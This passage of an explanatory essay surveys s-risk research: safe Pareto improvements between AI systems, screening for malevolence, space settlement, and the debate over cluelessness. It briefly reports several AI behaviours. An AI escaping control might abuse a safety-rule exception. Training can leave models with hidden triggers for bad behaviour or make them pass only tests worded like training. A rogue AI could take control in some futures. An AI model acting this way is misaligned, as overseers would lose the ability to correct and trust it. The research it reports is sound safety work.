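| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because all the payoffs change in the same way, each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and should make the same choice. The drivers don't need to agree on who would have won. Some of the new payoffs require one driver to pay the other, or to make a concession that would never be rational in the original game, so the scheme works only if the drivers can enforce their promises.

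The main danger is that people become more reckless when conflict does less harm, as a driver with good insurance might. Suppose two AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of a war that would cause 100 units of suffering, so expected suffering is 10 units. A safe Pareto improvement halves the damage, but it is safe only if the systems' demands stay the same. If both respond by demanding more, and this raises the chance of war to 25 per cent, expected suffering rises to 12.5 units.

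In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two conditions meant to prevent this. Under participation independence, an AI system demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires the demand to be the same as if the system had known in advance that the other side would not take part. A system that demands 60 per cent of a resource from everyone, but would have settled for 50 per cent if it had expected no safe Pareto improvement, meets only participation independence. Such a system could also cause a real war with an opponent that refuses to take part.

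The timing of a surrogate goal matters for the same reason. An AI system that adopts the goal before deciding how much to demand has something to lose when it decides. But if somebody else sets the demands before the goal is adopted, knowing that any threat will target the surrogate, they may demand too much.

The parties may also fail to agree on which improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common. But payments tended to make choosing between them harder, since each side could hold out for a bigger share of the gains. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each party would prefer to take part. The existing results assume, for instance, that the parties commit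 themselves simultaneously and can check how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It is unclear whether real AI systems could meet these conditions.

Other methods of helping AI systems cooperate have backfired in experiments. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five methods on six language models in 1,535 games. Contracts slightly improved results on average, but in the game of Chicken they raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, and letting the models exchange messages raised it to 26 per cent. When models learned that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight. A mediator worked best overall. None of these methods was a safe Pareto improvement, but the results show that a measure can help on average and still do harm in the situations where conflict is most dangerous.

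CLR's 2026 programme is partly an attempt to avoid such mistakes. In February, CLR held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. Outside participants recommended clarifying the concepts and testing models for plainly bad behaviour. CLR published its research agenda in April. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) then explained how to look for models that rashly make commitments that would later rule out SPIs. CLR is also building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs.

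A sensible safety rule could also accidentally prevent these improvements. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case, but this could be risky because a system trying to escape control might claim that the exception applies.

CLR recognises that its own tests could backfire. If companies used them to train models, the models might become too slow to make helpful commitments. CLR therefore looks for narrow and obvious mistakes instead of trying to change how models bargain in general, and it plans to keep its benchmark private for now. It also thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without its help. If so, the work would do less good, and a smaller harm would be enough to outweigh the benefit.

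The programme is small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its *Summer Update 2026* that limited staff capacity is holding the programme back. CLR planned a four-week online course for August, partly to find people to hire.

### Screening for malevolence

Some threats come from people who enjoy cruelty and might never accept a surrogate. Althaus and Baumann drew attention to this danger in 2020. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so people who want others to suffer may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. One response is to screen people seeking powerful positions for these traits.

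Even an accurate test would make many mistakes if dangerous people are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous people and 495 harmless ones, so about 85 per cent of those flagged would be harmless. The test would also pass ten dangerous candidates, who might be the most skilled manipulators and would now have a result suggesting they are safe.

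A ruler who controlled the test could also use it to disqualify rivals, and officials might start calling dissidents psychopaths. The safest uses would therefore let nobody exclude a candidate on the result of one test, and would let candidates see the evidence and appeal to an independent body.

Measures that limit everyone's power avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on identifying cruel people. DiGiovanni recommends stable democracies, as well as stronger internal checks and better security at AI companies. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether choosing some officials by lottery would help, since people who seek power would have no advantage. These ideas are reasonable, but a lottery would sometimes choose a cruel person and could replace an experienced official with a novice.

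The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now concentrates on malevolence in AI models. It reports that it made malevolence its second focus area for 2021 and planned to study how AI systems might come to want suffering. By summer 2026, its experimental team had decided to narrow its work on AI personas to malevolent ones.

The team's best-known remedy, inoculation prompting, could backfire in two ways. Because researchers tell the model to misbehave during training, it may learn to behave well only until someone gives it a similar instruction. It may also link the bad behaviour to the exact wording used in training, so that the problem seems fixed in tests that use different words. A February 2026 post listed on LessWrong's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* page warns about this second problem in its title, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Another post, from August,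 proposes a more selective method to limit hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Researchers can find such problems quickly in a language model, whereas a flawed test for politicians might do damage for years before anyone noticed.

### Space settlement

Slowing down space settlement, which could multiply almost any kind of suffering, might backfire. If the people who worry about suffering hold back, those who settle space first may be the ones who care least about it.

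Staying on Earth would not help any wild animals that already suffer on other planets. But a campaign to settle space for their sake could greatly increase suffering if the settlers brought wildlife with them or built an economy that exploited digital minds. DiGiovanni therefore favours making future settlers more willing to help such animals, without making settlement itself more likely.

The effect of human space settlement on suffering also depends on the values of any extraterrestrial civilisations. Suppose human settlement of a region would cause 5 units of suffering, while another civilisation would cause 20 units there if humans stayed away. Human settlement would reduce expected suffering if there were more than a 25 per cent chance that the other civilisation would arrive in humans' absence. This assumes that humans could keep it out peacefully. If the two fought over the region,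 the result could be worse than either settling it alone.

Nobody can test any of this directly. Researchers can model how common other civilisations are and how quickly they might spread, but they can't use astronomy to learn how kind those civilisations would be. For now, research on these questions seems safer than campaigning for or against space settlement. It would also make sense to seek agreement on protecting sentient beings before settlement begins, because settlers might have an interest in refusing.

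### Targeted or broad measures

DiGiovanni describes a spectrum from targeted measures, which aim to block a specific path to an s-risk, to broad ones, which should help against many such paths. Surrogate goals are towards the targeted end, while moral circle expansion and better political institutions are towards the broad end. The general worry about unknown effects applies to both kinds of measure, but in different ways.

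The effects of a targeted measure may be easier to foresee, but the measure can depend on many assumptions about the future. If a plan works only when five independent assumptions are true, and each is 70 per cent likely, it has about a 17 per cent chance of working. Researchers who forget an assumption will overestimate that chance.

A broad measure depends less on a single forecast. Stable democratic institutions could help against a cruel ruler, an AI arms race or a danger that nobody has thought of yet. But they also affect economic growth, technology, war and much else, and some of those effects could increase suffering. Broad work can also give future people the knowledge and institutions to deal with s-risks, since they will know more about the dangers, though they may have less time to act.

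The distinction between targeted and broad measures is of limited use because a narrow technical project can have wide effects. DiGiovanni classes alignment research as relatively targeted, yet it could change who controls extremely powerful AI. It matters at least as much whether people can test a measure on a small scale and reverse it. Developers can try surrogate goals in simulated negotiations and abandon them if they fail, whereas campaigners can't easily withdraw a moral idea once millions of people have adopted it.

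This is a good reason for a small field to put much of its effort into measures it can test. But a measure can work as intended in tests even if the danger it addresses isn't real. Someone who finds wars between AI systems too speculative has little reason to fund surrogate goals, even if they test well, and would do better to support limits on rulers' power that are worth having anyway.

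## Whether anyone can tell if the work does more good than harm

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025 because he had come to doubt that anyone can tell whether work against s-risks lowers or raises expected total suffering. For six years he had thought this work was the most important thing in the world, but over the previous year or so he had found arguments about this kind of cluelessness increasingly convincing.

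Clifton thought someone with his doubts shouldn't lead the organisation, but he did not call the work harmful. He stayed on part-time, mostly to help with the handover, and took a second part-time job leading animal welfare grantmaking at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought his values as a whole were more likely to favour that work, but he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem.

The three members of CLR's conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had reached a similar view, but the other staff and the board had not. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as interim research director. They accepted that CLR was probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the problem is worse because the outcomes CLR wants to prevent are unlikely. (The expected benefit of making an unlikely disaster slightly less likely is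 so small that a minor side effect could outweigh it.) They were still convinced that the mission should continue, and planned to use the doubts to refine CLR's strategy. They did not explain in their announcement where they thought the argument fails.

CLR's own conceptual researchers lost confidence, which is some evidence for the argument, but they worked it out together, so their judgments are not independent. DiGiovanni kept working at CLR and wrote its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, so a researcher can accept the argument without having to quit.

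### From uncertainty to unawareness

Long-run effects are hard to predict. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates simple sources of cluelessness from complex ones. In a simple case, a person who stops to tie a shoelace might delay a stranger, change which child the stranger later conceives, and so alter centuries of history. Greaves thinks such cases are unproblematic because the possibilities cancel out, since stopping is no more likely to produce a tyrant than walking on.

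In complex cases, people have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Moral circle expansion, for instance, might protect digital minds but might also make them targets for extortionists, and nothing suggests that the two effects cancel out.

DiGiovanni argues that unawareness is a major source of complex cluelessness in "The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance", a sequence of four posts from 2025. No one has thought of some possible outcomes, and people have only a rough idea of other outcomes. For instance, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one where the AI leaves humans 1 per cent of everything it can reach.

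People are also unaware of a great deal when they eat a sandwich, but they can safely ignore it because they understand sandwiches well and have eaten many without serious harm. They have no such understanding or experience of how their actions affect all sentient beings for the rest of time, which is what impartial altruists say they care about.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises.

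- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
- If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason in either direction.
- Everyone understands the total consequences of every real action that coarsely.

If all three are true, nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other.

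### How an expected value can have both signs

Suppose a project either helps (+1) or does harm (−1). If *p* is the chance that it helps, its expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Now suppose the evidence only narrows *p* to between 0.45 and 0.65.

| Chance that the project helps | Expected value of acting | Expected value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | +0.1 | 0 |
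| 0.65 | +0.3 | 0 |

Someone whose best guess is a 0.55 probability that the work does more good than harm should act. The rule of maximality, however, excludes an option only if another is better on every admissible probability. If 0.45 and 0.65 are both admissible, acting is worse than abstaining at the first and better at the second, so the rule excludes neither. Mogensen (2020) argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that many of effective altruists' priority rankings seem to conflict with this rule.

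A small advantage might not settle this choice, whereas it would break a tie. If acting also brought a guaranteed benefit of 0.05, its expected value would range from −0.05 to +0.35, and the rule would still exclude neither option. Acting would come out ahead at every probability only if the benefit exceeded 0.1.

DiGiovanni argues that acting on the middle of the range would bring back arbitrary precision, since the range is meant to express the lack of any reason to favour one weighting over another. DiGiovanni accepts that the limits of 0.45 and 0.65 are arbitrary too, and defends the model only as the "least bad formalization" of a vague state of mind.

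DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the method to AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. The model divides possible futures into four kinds according to whose values get locked in. In one pair of estimates, AI control work changes the probabilities in the same way, and only the value of a future under benevolent humans differs.

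| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, hopeful estimate | Value, bleak estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

Whether the work does more good than harm depends on how much better benevolent humans would be than a rogue AI, given everything either might do with the universe. Other pairs of estimates keep the values of the outcomes fixed and vary the work's effects. The work might make rogue AI more likely by leaving companies complacent, or it might push the world towards a great war. DiGiovanni credits Leskelä with distinguishing these two ways to be wrong. People can misjudge whether an outcome is worth aiming for, and they can misjudge whether their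 efforts will lead to it without doing worse damage elsewhere.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are made up, so the model can illustrate the argument but can't prove it. In the example above, anyone confident that a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42 on this scale would conclude that the work is beneficial.

The case for wide ranges rests largely on how people come up with considerations. Those who like to act may think mostly of reasons why a plan will work, and anxious people may think mostly of ways it could backfire. The considerations they hear from others depend on their friends and favourite forums. Suppose a campaigner for digital minds realises that a hostile AI could exploit the sympathy the campaign creates. This is presumably some evidence about the dangers the campaigner still hasn't thought of, but it's very hard to say how much.

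### Whether to trust a best guess

Critics of the argument mostly say that people should use their best guess anyway. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-a-Wish, a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. The malaria charity clearly does more good in the short run, but the final result depends on many obscure questions. Lewis attributes the discomfort this causes to how easily further thought could change a guess, but holds that a fragile guess can still be used. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and Lewis thinks similar reasoning should produce guesses about long-run effects that are better than nothing.

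Guessing the sign of a project's effect slightly better than chance would be enough to do more good than harm on average. In the +1 and −1 example, someone who was right about the sign 51 per cent of the time would gain an average of 0.02 per project.

DiGiovanni answers that intuitions about cosmic consequences may track something other than the truth, such as which considerations are popular. Wars and elections also depend on fairly familiar human behaviour. Good forecasters agree much less on stranger questions, and their estimates of the risk from AI have differed by several orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that forecasting skill carries over, but it doesn't show that the skill disappears completely, and Lewis's argument requires only that a little of it remains.

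Carl Shulman objects that vaguer probabilities lead to worse decisions. DiGiovanni replies that calling a decision better or worse already assumes some precise way of scoring it. Forecasting tournaments have such a method because someone eventually checks the answers, but nobody will ever score a decision by its effect on all future suffering.

Others try to show that incomparable options make people exploitable. Suppose someone has the project with its extra benefit of 0.05. Since abstaining is not clearly worse, they might swap the project for doing nothing, and later swap doing nothing for the project without the benefit. They would then have given up 0.05 for no reason. They can avoid this loss by remembering what they gave up and refusing the second swap. Defenders of the objection say that a rational choice should depend only on future outcomes, but DiGiovanni finds this principle much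 less plausible than the argument's own premises.

Everyone has to choose something, but that doesn't settle much. Someone who must open one of two sealed boxes will open one, but having to choose gives them no reason to think it holds the better prize. In an earlier post, *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues more generally that the usual arguments for always having determinate beliefs fail.

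MacAskill suggests treating the unknown effects as cancelling out, as in the shoelace case. DiGiovanni replies that they stop cancelling as soon as somebody discovers a new consideration, because the discovery is evidence about what else people have missed. Robi Rahman, commenting on the 2026 post, called this great news because people can correct their errors if they have evidence about the direction of those errors. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions at once and doesn't show which correction to make.

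The August 2026 essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical scepticism, the doubt that an outside world exists. If people had to give up every belief they couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, they would have hardly any left. DiGiovanni agrees that people must take some things for granted, but doubts that these include beliefs about which action is best for the whole universe. The comparison seems weakest on this point, because everyday experience keeps confirming that tables exist, whereas nothing that happens at CLR this year could confirm that its work lowers suffering over the next million years.

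### Lasting states, future capacity and virtue

DiGiovanni's beginner's guide recommended aiming at persistent states as an answer to cluelessness, but the later sequence presents this as much less promising. Suppose an action shifts ten percentage points of probability from a future ruled by a rogue AI to one ruled by benevolent humans, and one point from the rogue AI to malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is 1 unit better than the rogue AI's and the malevolent one is 20 units worse, the expected change is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, because, as with near misses, the small chance of a far worse outcome outweighs the likely gain.

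Another suggestion is to leave the hard decisions to wiser successors, and meanwhile save money, do research and build a community. This appeals to a small field, and it has few side effects if done quietly. But a donor who saves may lead others to save as well, depriving a project that would have turned out well. Researchers' views of what is important may also change, and not always for the better. DiGiovanni thinks that even these side effects are too hard to weigh against the benefits. They seem minor for someone who puts money in a savings account, but the argument applies even to small effects, as long as they can't be compared with the equally speculative benefit.

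Tomasik recommends considering what would have worked in the past. An altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen the modern world, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would help, and would probably have been right. DiGiovanni objects that this altruist had to improve only two centuries of human life on one planet, where people's behavior stayed fairly familiar. The record looks worse if we count animals, since stable and prosperous societies also built factory farms.

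In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding replies by considering what would follow if people were clueless about the long-term effects of their actions, while not being convinced that they are. Vinding imagines a general who could stop soldiers from torturing people but has no idea what this would lead to over the centuries. A compassionate person would stop them. Vinding thinks virtue can also support effectiveness, because it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than ten, even if nobody knows which choice reduces total suffering.

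If people can't tell whether any action makes the future better, they also can't justify violence or deceit by claiming that it would, and the ordinary reasons against both still apply.

Virtue is less useful to s-risk researchers for choosing a cause. A compassionate person has an obvious reason to help someone in front of them, but compassion alone doesn't show that research on bargaining between future AI systems helps anyone. To conclude that it does, a researcher needs some estimate of the research's effects, and the argument casts doubt on such estimates.

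Vinding has another reply for people who care only about consequences. Someone might have 95 per cent confidence in a theory that counts all consequences, however far in the future, and 5 per cent in one that counts only the consequences people can realistically assess. If the first theory gives no guidance, that person can follow the second. In one of Vinding's models, 99 per cent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years, and in another almost all of it lies within 10,000 years. Some s-risks could arise within those periods, but the second theory would count the effects of work on them only if people could realistically assess those effects.

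### Whether signs have really flipped

Part of the argument is that people have often discovered that something they thought helpful was harmful, so they should expect more such discoveries. In August 2026 Ben West, another critic, asked on the EA Forum for the clearest real example. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. If a cow provides as much meat as 150 chickens, a family that switches from beef to chicken has 150 chickens killed for every cow it spares. Many campaigners presumably thought that eating less beef was clearly good until they learned this. DiGiovanni also cited early warnings about dangerous AI, which may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it.

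West was not persuaded that people had been unaware of these dangers. He had read about the replacement of large animals by small ones in a 2007 essay by Tomasik, and in 2015 had heard someone say that an AI safety organisation was doing harm by attracting attention to AI. He thought people knew about the dangers but misjudged their size. He also thought new considerations were appearing more slowly, since effective altruists mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had known of the dangers only in outline and gave them too little weight because they couldn't see how the harm would happen.

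Another participant thought the movement was too young to provide good examples and proposed gunpowder instead. Alchemists discovered it while looking for a way to live for ever, and could hardly have imagined modern artillery. West accepted that a lack of recent examples doesn't rule out future ones.

Suppose a plan looks good, and each consideration that people have missed has an independent 10 per cent chance of reversing that judgment. With five such considerations, the plan still has a 66 per cent chance of being good, and with 20 the chance is 50.6 per cent. The original judgment then tells us almost nothing, but the plan is still more likely to be good than bad, so someone who trusts these numbers should still act on it. DiGiovanni denies that anyone can know the numbers. If a missed consideration might be more likely than not to reverse the judgment, the chance could also fall below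 half. West's examples weaken the evidence that reversals are common, but they don't establish how likely a reversal is.

### The competition of August 2026

The dispute drew far more people during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026. An essay competition invited critiques of DiGiovanni's sequence and attracted 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the judges awarded three prizes but withheld another, worth up to $50,000, for an exceptional solution or a decisive critique. The winning essays had not significantly changed the judges' minds.

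Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize with an argument about gambles. Suppose every probability from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent is admissible for some claim, and the choice is between these options.

| Option | Lives saved if the claim is true | Lives saved if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the claim | 100 | 0 |
| Bet against it | 0 | 100 |
| Play safe | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to pick a bet | 50 on average | 50 on average |

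Neither bet beats playing safe under every admissible probability, but the coin toss does. So even a clueless person can have reason to prefer one action to another. Thornley then argues that people should avoid any action that isn't best under at least one admissible probability. Giving exactly $5 to Make-a-Wish probably fails this test, because no amount of reflection would make it look better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. An action passes if it is uniquely best under a person's best guess, so people may go back to acting on their best guesses.

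If people can really identify such actions, this refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified. It helps less in deciding whether to do s-risk research. In the earlier example, acting is best at a probability of 0.65 and abstaining is best at 0.45, so Thornley's rule allows both. Clifton, one of the judges, thought that being best on a single admissible probability is very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one admissible probability and terrible on another, where campaigning for a pause is better.

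Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticises maximality for being too sensitive to outliers. Under this rule, one should go ahead with a project if the admissible probabilities that it helps range from 0.51 to 0.65, but this no longer follows if a single further probability of 0.49 becomes admissible.

Vinding would instead measure how strongly the evidence favours an option. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected-value ranges by half the ranges' combined width. For the range from 0.51 to 0.65, acting scores 0.16 ÷ 0.14, or about 1.14, against abstaining. Extending the range down to 0.49 lowers the score only to about 0.88. The score for the original example, from 0.45 to 0.65, is 0.5, which is moderate support for acting.

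Clifton found the idea interesting but thought the limits of such ranges are too vague in practice to yield a score. Mogensen, another judge, wondered how a yes-or-no question about which option to prefer could be answered in degrees. A commenter on the essay doubted that a set of probabilities contains any useful information beyond what holds under all of them. Vinding's method removes the sudden jump, but people who disagree about the limits will also disagree about the score.

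The other second-place essay, by a writer called Impartial Partially, defended a version of bracketing. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) had developed this approach to capture the common-sense idea that people should set aside consequences they are clueless about. The essay's version compares the options for each person separately, and ignores people for whom nobody can tell which option is better. A child who would otherwise catch malaria has a clear interest in a bed net, and it seems wrong to override that interest because of effects nobody can assess.

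It is hard to decide which people a donation affects in ways nobody can assess. A donation changes who will exist in the distant future, and one could argue that it clearly benefits some of these people and clearly harms others. DiGiovanni became more sympathetic to this version of bracketing but doubted that it would give much practical guidance.

In the shortlisted essay *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks at what point our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust our best guess. DiGiovanni places it somewhere between deciding whether to eat a sandwich and deciding how to improve the universe. S-risk measures such as tests on current AI models fall on both sides of that point, because researchers can predict a test's effect on a model much better than its effect on the future.

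The judges' verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Among the judges, DiGiovanni wrote the argument, Clifton had collaborated on related work, and Mogensen, who had no part in the sequence, had defended a similar conclusion. One of the organisers said attempts to recruit other experts had failed. The essays are better evidence, and they show that critics can weaken parts of the argument without agreeing on what should replace it.

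### Near-term work and doing nothing

Taken at face value, the argument applies to giving out mosquito nets as much as to s-risk research. Saving a child changes population, economic growth and perhaps the chance of a global catastrophe, and these effects last for as long as there are people. Someone who counts them all has no more reason to choose the nets than the research. The usual case for putting present suffering first therefore needs a further principle, such as bracketing, that lets people set the distant effects aside.

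Even then, it can be unclear whether near-term work does more good than harm. DiGiovanni describes a reform that improves the lives of farmed chickens but raises the price of their meat, so some shoppers buy fish and shrimp instead. Suppose the reform removes between 5 and 30 per cent of the chickens' suffering, and the extra fish and shrimp add between 0.5 and 25 per cent as much suffering as the chickens had before. The net result could range from a 29.5 per cent reduction to a 20 per cent increase. Researchers can narrow these figures by studying what shoppers buy, but nobody can do the same for the effects of s-risk research on distant centuries. DiGiovanni tentatively favours more humane slaughter of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, partly because any rise in their price would push shoppers towards larger animals, so they would eat fewer animals overall.

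Doing nothing is no safer, because a researcher who leaves the field will still take another job, spend money and influence other people, and the total effect is just as hard to assess. In the example with probabilities from 0.45 to 0.65, maximality does not favor abstaining over acting.

The same goes for trying to stop the work. A donor who persuaded CLR to close and spend its money on nets could not claim to have improved the world on balance, because on some of the admissible probabilities the research would have prevented an enormous amount of suffering. DiGiovanni concludes that people who accept the argument need other reasons to act, such as honesty, compassion and care for those close to them. These reasons may well lead someone away from s-risk research, as they seem to have helped lead Clifton towards work on animals, but cluelessness alone is not a reason to leave.
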